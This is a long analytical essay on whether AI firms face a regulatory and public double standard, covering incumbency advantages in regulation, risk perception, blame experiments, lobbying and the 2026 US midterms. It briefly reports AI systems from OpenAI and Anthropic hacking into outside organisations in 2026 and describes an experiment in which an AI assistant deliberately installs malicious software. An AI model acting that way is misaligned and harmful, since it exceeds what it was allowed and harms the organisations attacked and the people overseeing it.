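The first drug for a disease also has an advantage. If it cures 60% of 100,000 patients, it helps 60,000 people. A second drug that also cures 60% would help only 24,000 of the remaining 40,000, and one that cures 80% would help only 32,000. Fewer patients press the regulator to approve the second drug, so its review takes longer. Large companies benefit if they tend to reach new markets first.

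Carpenter cites Mary Olson's finding that the FDA approved drugs faster for firms that had submitted more applications. This fits his model, but it would also fit a captured FDA. A better test would compare firms with equally long records but different political connections. Carpenter does not rule out capture, and he notes that a firm with political influence would gain even more from being early. His model explains why screening favours experienced firms, but because it assumes that screening exists, it does not explain why Congress required it for new chemicals and not for old ones.

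### What inexperience costs a firm

In *The Cost of Inexperience*, Eyal-Cohen (2018) argues that rules burden newcomers more than established companies because newcomers still have to learn them. She imagines two companies developing delivery drones. One already makes surveillance drones and knows the air-safety rules, while the other has a better drone but no experience. If learning the rules costs $1 million and the newcomer sells 1,000 drones, each drone costs $1,000 more. The older company paid to learn the rules years ago and has spread the expense over everything it has sold since.

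Experienced firms can also shape the rules before a newcomer hears of them. In the early 1980s, Indian Head wanted to sell plastic tubing for electrical wires. It needed the approval of a private association whose electrical code many states and cities had adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing packed the association's annual meeting with new members who came only to vote no. Allied Tube, the largest of these makers, recruited 155 people, including a sales director's wife, and the steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. The proposal failed, and Indian Head sued under antitrust law. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the vote-packing was not protected political activity.

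Eyal-Cohen focuses on a company's experience rather than its age alone. An old company can be a beginner in a new market, and a start-up can hire managers who know the regulator well. When Google entered the market for AI chatbots, for instance, it had lawyers who had dealt with competition and privacy authorities for years. A rule that places a heavy burden on beginners can still be a good one, since it may be worth $1,000 a drone to keep drones from falling on people.

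### When regulation comes too late

Screening protects the public only where a legislature has provided for it. Wansley argues that agencies otherwise tend to regulate new technologies too late. An American agency must normally publish a proposal, answer comments, estimate costs and benefits, and be ready to defend its reasoning in court before it can issue a rule. An agency that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is will struggle to do any of this, so it waits. Meanwhile, small firms grow or sell to large ones, the industry forms a trade association, and the public gets used to the product. By the time the agency has the evidence it needs, the industry may be strong enough to block the rule.

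Fracking, in which drillers force liquid into rock to release oil and gas, is Wansley's most detailed example. A small independent producer in Texas worked out how to get gas from shale this way in 1998. In 2000, shale supplied only about 2% of American natural gas. He thinks that was the time to test whether the method polluted groundwater. Instead, larger companies gradually took over and local economies came to depend on drilling. The campaign group Common Cause calculated that the companies involved raised their yearly lobbying budget from $29.1 million in 2001 to $110.2 million in 2010. In 2015, a federal judge suspended new rules for fracking on public land, partly because the government had no confirmed case of the process contaminating groundwater.

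Fracking is an unclear example because the technique was fairly new but the industry was old and well connected. Congress exempted most fracking from federal drinking-water permits in 2005, and some environmental laws already exempted oil and gas operations in general. The industry's influence may therefore have mattered more than the agency's delay.

E-cigarettes are a better example, though an imperfect one. The share of American high school students who had used one in the past month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 13.4% in 2014. Cigarette companies began buying e-cigarette makers in 2012, and Wansley feared that one of the most powerful industries in Washington would now oppose tighter rules. The FDA issued its rule anyway, a few months after he published. But because of the delay, unreviewed products were already on sale everywhere, and the FDA has struggled to remove them, which is much harder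 than refusing permission to a product that has not gone on sale.

Wansley's main worry about self-driving cars was the reverse. American car makers certify their own vehicles, so nobody had to approve the technology in advance. By a common estimate, driver error accounts for about 93% of collisions, so the technology might save many lives, but Wansley feared that one widely reported crash would turn people against it. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of General Motors' Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Both companies later gave up their robotaxi projects, but Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, continued to expand. So far, the crashes have hurt individual companies more than the technology.

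Wansley would let agencies ban a risky new technology temporarily while they run experiments on it. He suggests that officials could have used a lottery to choose which proposed fracking sites could be drilled, then compared the groundwater at drilled and undrilled sites. If the water had been significantly dirtier at the drilled sites, companies could not easily have blamed something else. This would probably have worked in about 2000, but it requires an agency to act before it has good evidence of harm, which is what Huber objected to.

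### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. He wrote that a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

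Parson (2016) points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that many societies have managed new technologies well, which would be impossible if this were literally true. A new engine may emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators can predict the harm. Accidents in aviation and nuclear power are harder to predict, but a limited number of skilled operators run the systems and can build in several layers of protection. When regulation lags behind, as it did with car exhaust, it often catches up, but that is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

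Harm is harder to control when it comes from a process scientists have only just discovered, as with chlorofluorocarbons, or when it depends on what people choose to do with the product. Control is also harder when one name covers many different activities, because a rule for all of them will restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Parson lists AI as an example.

Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge himself advised making mistakes easier to correct. He recommended keeping several technologies available and building many small installations rather than a few huge ones, so that society could change course without great expense.

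### Which account fits AI

Huber's complaint is most convincing when a law screens only new products and the new product would replace something more dangerous. Wansley's is most convincing when no law screens the product and it spreads faster than evidence about it. Frontier AI mostly fits the second case. An American company needs no one's permission to release a general chatbot that answers medical questions, although software that diagnoses disease from scans generally needs the FDA's. The FDA would require the same of an established medical company, though the developer of the scanning software may feel singled out.

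Some features of AI fit Wansley's account of entrenchment. The leading developers formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and several now have military contracts. But AI remains unpopular, and most Americans oppose a data centre near their homes, so the public has not accepted AI as he feared it would accept e-cigarettes. Strict regulation of AI may still be politically possible.

His remedy would be harder to apply. A randomised trial could show whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice, but Wansley concedes that such experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks, the ones many of AI's critics fear most. Huber's preferred test, comparing a new product with the one it replaces, has a similar limit. It works for a self-driving car, which can be compared with human drivers, but if a model could help someone make a new biological weapon, there would be no older product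 whose danger it reduced.

AI firms now mostly escape this bias against new products, but a licensing law for powerful models could create it. If the law exempted models already on sale, today's newcomers would become protected incumbents. Even an impartial licensing office would probably approve OpenAI's next model faster than an unknown company's first, for the reasons in Carpenter's model.

Legislators can reduce these effects. The European Union's AI Act gave developers of models released before August 2025 two more years to comply, which is grandfathering with an end date. California imposes its main planning duty only on large developers. This spares small firms much of the burden that Eyal-Cohen describes, but a small firm with a dangerous model also has fewer duties.

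The case for screening AI also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes correctable therefore supports stricter checks before a company releases a downloadable model. But downloadable models also give users alternatives to a few large suppliers, and Collingridge wanted to preserve alternatives too.

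## Why the press and the public notice new firms

AI developers face fewer binding rules than chemical makers or nuclear plants, yet Americans view AI about as negatively as they view the oil industry. Researchers who study organisations, risk and journalism have suggested several reasons why people might be warier of something new. But much of their evidence comes from tiny start-ups, self-driving cars and hiring software, and it may not apply to a company like OpenAI.

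### The liability of newness

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations are more likely to fail than old ones, and called this the "liability of newness". The people in a new organisation are often strangers to one another. They have to learn unfamiliar jobs, raise money quickly and win customers' trust at the same time, whereas an established firm did most of this years ago.

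According to AcaWiki's summary of *Fools rush in?*, a 1994 article by Howard Aldrich and Marlene Fiol, a new industry needs two kinds of legitimacy. It has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it and take it for granted, and sociopolitical legitimacy when they think it follows accepted rules and standards. An industry can have the first without fully having the second. Most people know roughly what an oil refinery does, for example, but many still object to it.

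Aldrich and Fiol proposed that a new industry can gain legitimacy faster through trade associations, educational curricula and joint lobbying. Oil and chemical companies began building such ties generations ago. The proposals are sensible, but the article is largely speculative and contains no new evidence.

In *Hybridity & Liability of Novelty*, Gümüsay and Smets distinguish new organisations from new kinds of organisation. They think the new kinds have a harder time because people may neither understand nor accept them. Anduril, for example, is a young company in the very old business of making arms. Google has existed since 1998 but may still struggle to win acceptance for selling general-purpose AI.

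Stinchcombe's original idea has proved hard to test. In *"The liability of newness" revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) point out that most researchers sampled from official registers of firms. A business usually appears there only after it has survived its founding months, the period that most interested Stinchcombe. Yang and Aldrich instead followed 1,030 American start-ups that interviewers had identified while the founders were still setting them up. About half closed within six years, and the monthly risk of closing fell by roughly half over the first 40 months.

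That supports Stinchcombe, but *Founding Condition, Learning and Organizational Life Chances* (Le Mens, Hannan and Polos) describes the wider evidence on age and failure as mixed. Some studies find that the risk of failure rises at first, as founders use up their initial money and goodwill. *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) adds that researchers have not always separated newness from smallness, since young firms are usually small.

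Smallness is hardly a problem for the leading AI firms. The average start-up in Yang and Aldrich's sample attracted $32,913 in its first year. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was about 45,000 times as much. Nor do AI firms lack customers. Nearly half of American adults reported using AI chatbots by June 2026, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

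The theory of fragile start-ups doesn't fit AI firms, but the idea of legitimacy might. Investors and customers accept these firms, though many of the same people, as voters or neighbours, distrust them. A lack of legitimacy could plausibly bring more hostile articles or official inquiries, but the research on newness doesn't show this. It mainly measures whether firms survive.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

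In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues started asking people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles. They asked how risky each one was and what qualities the risk had, including whether people choose it, whether they can control it and whether it could kill many people at once. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) quotes a passage in which Slovic and his colleagues complained that statistical summaries neglect such qualities.

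Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Hazards that people thought catastrophic, for instance, also tended to seem uncontrollable. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines related ratings into a few scores:

score of a hazard = Σ (weight of each quality × average rating of the hazard on that quality)

Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the pattern. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair, while unfamiliarity covers those that seem new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. The weights are largest for the qualities most closely tied to each factor.

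These scores help explain why the public and experts disagree. In one early comparison, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely.

The table below places energy, chemicals and AI on the two dimensions. Slovic's surveys support the high dread score for nuclear power. The other entries are judgements based on his criteria.

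| Hazard | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station | Low to moderate | Low |
| Nuclear power station | Very high | Moderate to high |
| Chemical plant | High if a leak could kill the neighbours | High if it may cause cancer years later |
| AI model that helps with homework | Low | Moderate, since it is new but people use it daily |
| AI model that might help to make a biological weapon | Very high | Very high |

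People who picture the homework helper will probably want much less regulation than people who picture the weapon, even if both groups are thinking of the same model. This may be another reason why the results of AI polls depend so heavily on wording.

Slovic found that the wish for strict regulation was much more closely related to dread than to unfamiliarity. If the same is true of AI, fear of a catastrophe matters more than newness, and an old industry with a dreaded product should attract similar concern, as nuclear power has for decades. But his participants rated hazards, not companies, so the results don't show how they would have judged the firms involved.

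### Experiments on machines and people

Experiments can test more directly whether people hold machines to a higher standard. Researchers describe the same event to two groups, changing only whether a person or a machine caused it, and often report the difference as an effect size:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

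Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,925 people how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. On average, respondents wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of American drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%, an effect size (*d*) of about 0.5.

Part of the explanation is that people overrate their own driving. In a separate, nationally representative sample of 896 Americans, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, and people who rated themselves highly also demanded more of self-driving cars. But when half the people in the larger experiment had this bias explained to them, they lowered their demands for human drivers, while any drop for self-driving cars was too small to detect. Participants were answering about imaginary rides, and people may be more relaxed once they have tried a real one.

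People's views of self-driving cars may also depend on how they use the road. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a survey in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer most from other people's driving mistakes, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

Judges also treat self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 American and Canadian judges a case about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver or the car's sensors. The judges read that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. In the first experiment, where the pedestrian was jaywalking, judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one, an effect size (*d*) of about 0.4. This difference could decide the case, because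 the pedestrian would receive nothing if she was mostly to blame. She would have recovered some money under 67% of the judges' decisions in the self-driving version and 51% in the human-driven version.

A different group of judges set compensation for pain and suffering. The average was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one, but the median was $100,000 in both cases, so a few very large awards strongly affected the averages. The same taxi company was the defendant throughout, so a general dislike of companies can't explain the difference. The driver's identity also mattered. Judges in Minnesota and Texas assigned 47% of the fault to a driver called Bonnie and 39% to one called Brad, and Bonnie's share was not significantly different from the self-driving car's.

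The results are less consistent when a person and a machine share control. The University of Exeter's *Public blame accidents on drivers more than their automated cars* (2019) describes research in which people blamed the driver more than the car when both had made a mistake. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports the opposite result from another study of partly automated cars.

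People can also be more lenient towards machines. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human specialist had given them low ratings. Among 770 Americans, outrage on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human (*d* = 0.42). The effect was smaller in a broader British sample of 1,503 (*d* = 0.26) and among 155 Norwegian technology workers (*d* = 0.34). Among the Norwegians, the workers who said they knew most about AI showed the largest gap.

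Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does because they doubt that software has prejudiced motives. When participants learned that the algorithm's programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, they were as outraged as they were at a human. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people saw more sexist motivation in an algorithm than in a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival research groups.

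People may also not extend this leniency to the company that uses the algorithm. In another experiment by Bigman and colleagues, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants than at one that used a person (24 out of 100, against 11). After they heard of it, their anger rose to 65 and 60 respectively, and the difference was not significant. In a further experiment, however, participants criticized the company that used the algorithm slightly less.

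People may judge a crash mainly by competence, and discrimination mainly by motive, if they expect machines to be very competent but to have little motive. That would fit most of these results, but a proper test would give the same people both kinds of case.

Promises of safety might also make people angrier when something goes wrong. Shariff and colleagues describe research in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In the same research, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the first was more dangerous overall. An AI firm that advertises its concern for safety might provoke a similar sense of betrayal. On the other hand, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by a biased algorithm when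 its programmers had a reputation for treating women fairly.

### Where the blame goes

In a newer experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among several parties in cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. About 36% blamed the AI system itself, which the law does not allow because an AI system is not a legal person. When the researchers asked them to divide the fault again without the AI system, some of the blame moved to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the relevant cases, depending on how the researchers counted. Blaming an AI system can therefore reduce the share of fault assigned to the company that deployed it.

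*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decisions equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but they considered the human adviser more responsible than the AI one. Neither result suggests that people are always harsher on AI.

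However, one system's misconduct can damage the reputation of others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told 684 Americans about an assistant who deliberately put malicious software on a company's equipment. Participants who read that the assistant was an AI thought worse of AIs in general, but those who read that it was human did not think worse of humans in general. The comparison is a little unfair because people already know many decent humans. In an earlier experiment with 720 people, the damage spread about equally for chatbots and human personal assistants.

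Older industries have the same problem, as chemical makers found before they adopted Responsible Care.

The main weakness of all these experiments as evidence for a double standard is that they compare machines with people, when the charge is about how AI companies are treated relative to other companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite research finding that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals, but that wouldn't explain a difference in how people judge OpenAI and DuPont, since both are corporations. A better experiment would describe one company hiding an unfavourable safety test and tell half the participants that it makes AI and the other half that it makes chemicals.

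### What reporters choose to cover

Newspapers can print only a fraction of what happens. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge suggested that events are more likely to become news if they are unexpected or negative, or if reporters can tell them as stories about particular people. They tested only part of their theory, using four newspapers' coverage of foreign crises, but many later accounts of news selection start from their list.

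AI firms get noticed partly because their products change every few months and many readers can name Sam Altman or Elon Musk but not the head of Lockheed Martin. Reporters also use the products themselves. A journalist can ask a chatbot for dangerous advice and publish the answer the same afternoon, but can't test a missile or take samples inside a chemical plant without permission.

Newspapers also have a stake in AI. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles, while other publishers have sold the company access to theirs. These interests could make coverage more critical or more favorable.

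Established firms give the press less that is new to report. Their lobbying changes little from year to year, so it rarely makes the news, and a trade association can keep their names out of the headlines. Some of the worst conduct also stays hidden for decades, as DuPont's did with the chemical C8.

Self-driving cars show how much novelty may matter. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. Shariff and colleagues say that none of those deaths received nearly as much attention as that of a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona. They didn't count articles, but the claim is easy to believe. People already knew Uber well, though, so the novelty was in the technology rather than the firm.

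Old companies also face close scrutiny after a disaster, as BP did after its 2010 oil spill. Novelty probably affects coverage more when a company's conduct is routine. But without a good comparison of how the press covers AI firms and older companies, the way journalists choose stories is only a plausible reason for closer attention to AI firms. Curiosity about a new product can also lead to friendly coverage, as the earlier British study of AI news found.

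### Warnings from inside the industry

AI firms also attract attention because their own people say the technology could be catastrophic. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

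In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk that month.

Similar cases are hard to find in the older industries. DuPont and Mobil, for example, played down the dangers of their products. A closer precedent comes from biology, where leading scientists publicly asked their colleagues in 1974 to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the research and temporarily stopped the riskier experiments there.

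Such warnings probably increase scrutiny. They make AI seem more frightening and less well understood, and they give reporters a conflict involving named people. People also tend to believe statements that seem to harm the speaker's interests. Some critics suspect that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful or to win favourable laws, but that suspicion is less convincing when the warning comes from an employee who has just given up a well-paid job.

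Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this explanation in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about a catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They did not test whether a warning has more effect when it comes from inside a company, or whether it makes people want closer scrutiny of that company.

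The 2026 warnings also cannot fully explain why AI is unpopular. It was already unpopular in March, four months before the letter, although the 2023 statement may have contributed to that. People were reacting to events as well. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026, which would have alarmed many people even if no employee had spoken.

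If the warnings do explain much of the attention, the charge of a double standard is weaker, because a letter from 1,100 oil workers warning of human extinction would presumably make headlines too. But defenders of AI firms could fairly reply that this rewards silence. If two companies had equally dangerous products, the one whose staff spoke openly would face more criticism, while the other might avoid it for as long as DuPont did.

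## How AI firms try to shape policy, and who accuses them of capture

The AI companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe also spend heavily to influence laws on AI. Critics on the left and the right call this regulatory capture. Some think the companies want strict rules that only they can afford to follow, while others think they want weak rules or none.

### What policy experts and news articles report

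*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer, and four were based in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

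| Means of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---:|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
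| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |

These numbers show what well-informed outsiders noticed, not how well each method worked. The list may also have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. They also disagreed about what regulation should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half the interviews. This disagreement makes capture hard to diagnose, because a charge of capture depends on a clear view of the public interest.

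Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were claims that regulation stifles innovation or is mere red tape, and violations or contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

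A sample of news stories can show that a tactic exists and give researchers cases to follow up. It is a poor measure of how common the tactic is, because journalists hear about speeches and open quarrels more often than about private meetings, and several newspapers may report the same speech. The four events attract both lobbyists and reporters, so an ordinary month might look different. Without a matching sample of articles about oil or chemicals, the total of 249 can't show that AI firms behave worse than firms in other industries.

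Even a perfect count of attempts at influence would not show capture. An executive who says a rule would stifle innovation may be right, and officials may ignore the claim anyway. A company that breaks copyright law has done something wrong, but this is capture only if the industry has also persuaded officials to tolerate it.

Both studies nevertheless found that the industry's influence depends heavily on how people talk about regulation. Their agreement gives the finding some support because their methods were so different, although policy experts also read the news, which may have shaped their views.

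### Lobbyists, industry bodies and universities

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of federal disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lobbyists who reported working on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
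| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyists who mentioned data centres | 68 | 406 |

The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned one of these subjects even once in 2025, so someone who spent most of the year on taxes could be in it. It misses lobbyists who wrote something vaguer, such as "energy infrastructure", when they meant data centres. It also doesn't distinguish between lobbyists for stricter rules and lobbyists for looser ones.

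Much of the growth came from companies that use AI rather than develop it. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the tax-software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Health care, finance and defence companies also lobbied on AI. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. Legislators therefore hear far more from businesses than from unions, universities and campaigners, but those businesses include hospitals and banks whose interests may differ from OpenAI's.

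Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their data show that lobbying rose while Congress passed no major AI law. This fits their conclusion but doesn't prove it, since Congress leaves many issues unresolved.

AI firms have also joined trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. A consulting firm run by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents the coalition in talks over the rules of a regional electricity market. A former senator and a former congressman chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which started in November 2025. Its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as ExxonMobil and the electricity company Duke Energy, so some newcomers and incumbents are on the same side over power for data centres.

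Academic funding is harder to add up because companies give computing time and free use of their models as well as grants. Individual announcements give some idea of the scale. In 2025 OpenAI promised a group of 15 research institutions $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and several charities started a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research.

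Older industries also paid for research, but university AI researchers often depend on companies for computing power as well as money, because few universities can afford the very large computers they need. One expert told Wei and colleagues that this dependence pushes academics towards research useful to whoever owns the computers. Another pointed out that a company can invite professors who already agree with it onto its advisory board, without having to change anyone's mind. This makes the company's influence hard to detect from what any one professor believes.

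### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The best-known AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards.

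Cryptocurrency and AI companies together spent $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). By the morning after the vote, news organisations had called 12 of the competitive races in which the two industries' super PACs had spent money. The side they backed had lost nine. Across the 12 races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures combine the two industries, so they don't show how effective the AI companies' spending was on its own.

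The crypto and AI industries said they had not lost the midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explained that their super PACs were undefeated in races their candidates were certain to win anyway. An overall success rate can therefore be misleading. A committee that backs 50 certain winners and loses nine of 12 close races can still claim an 85% success rate.

The AI super PACs' largest general-election bet failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped to shape some key races as Democrats won control of Congress. In late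 October, before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

These results are good evidence that AI companies can't simply buy the Congress they want, but weaker evidence that their money had no effect. The super PACs spent much of it on races that were hard to win, and a legislator who survived an expensive campaign may be more careful about AI bills.

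### What companies tell regulators in writing

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies use public comments on proposed rules as a means of information capture.

The researchers began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unusable files, they had 2,664. They used a language model to find the citations in each comment and checked its results against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. Then they compared comments of equal length from different kinds of organisation.

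Businesses gave fewer citations than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws about three times as often as businesses, so firms may be leaving the legal arguments to their trade associations.

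Companies did not cite their own work unusually often, contrary to what Tran and colleagues had expected and earlier research on public health had found. Only 38 of the 779 commenters made more than half of all the self-citations, and 13 of these were civil society groups. But when businesses cited themselves, 64% of the works were preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38% for universities.

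The results count against the idea that AI firms are capturing regulators through public comments alone, but they don't rule out information capture by other routes. A company's most useful evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which it can describe without citing anything or share in a private meeting. The business category also includes every kind of company, from AI developers to their customers. The researchers measured the evidence people submitted, not whether the agencies acted on it.

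### Two opposite accusations

Some critics say AI firms want strict rules, a charge close to Stigler's original theory of rules that keep competitors out. Others say the firms want weak rules, which would be corrosive capture.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared weak rules. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors. One of them thought AI firms had no reason to seek such protection because they had not yet found a way to make money, and another thought it would hardly matter when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is now out of date. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

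Both accusations can be true of different companies. The experts described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a wide exemption for open-source models. Cédric O, a former French official who helped found the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have spared it from some requirements. In this case the revolving door benefited a newcomer, and the aim was to weaken a rule rather than hinder a rival. The effort only partly succeeded. The final act exempts all but the most powerful open-source models from some duties.

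One company can also push both for and against regulation. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, and in November 2026 he and Sam Altman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. People can change their minds, or favour federal limits and oppose state ones, but neither the funding nor the call for limits alone shows what OpenAI wants.

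Groups outside the AI industry could capture an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of many entrenched groups, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups could press a central regulator to protect them from competition. If they succeeded, AI firms would be the victims of capture, much as barge operators were when the Interstate Commerce Commission sided with the railroads.

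### Amodei's proposals

The clearest test of the first accusation is a set of proposals that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for frontier AI firms. Further passages in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, give the details:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they started to train it or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
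- Government agencies, or outside bodies that the government licensed, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to help build later ones. This is meant to prevent models from building ever stronger successors without human understanding.
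- The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses use.

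A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. But the start-up would pay nothing if the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, as California's does for its main planning duty. Whether the proposals would shut out small rivals therefore depends mostly on which companies they cover.

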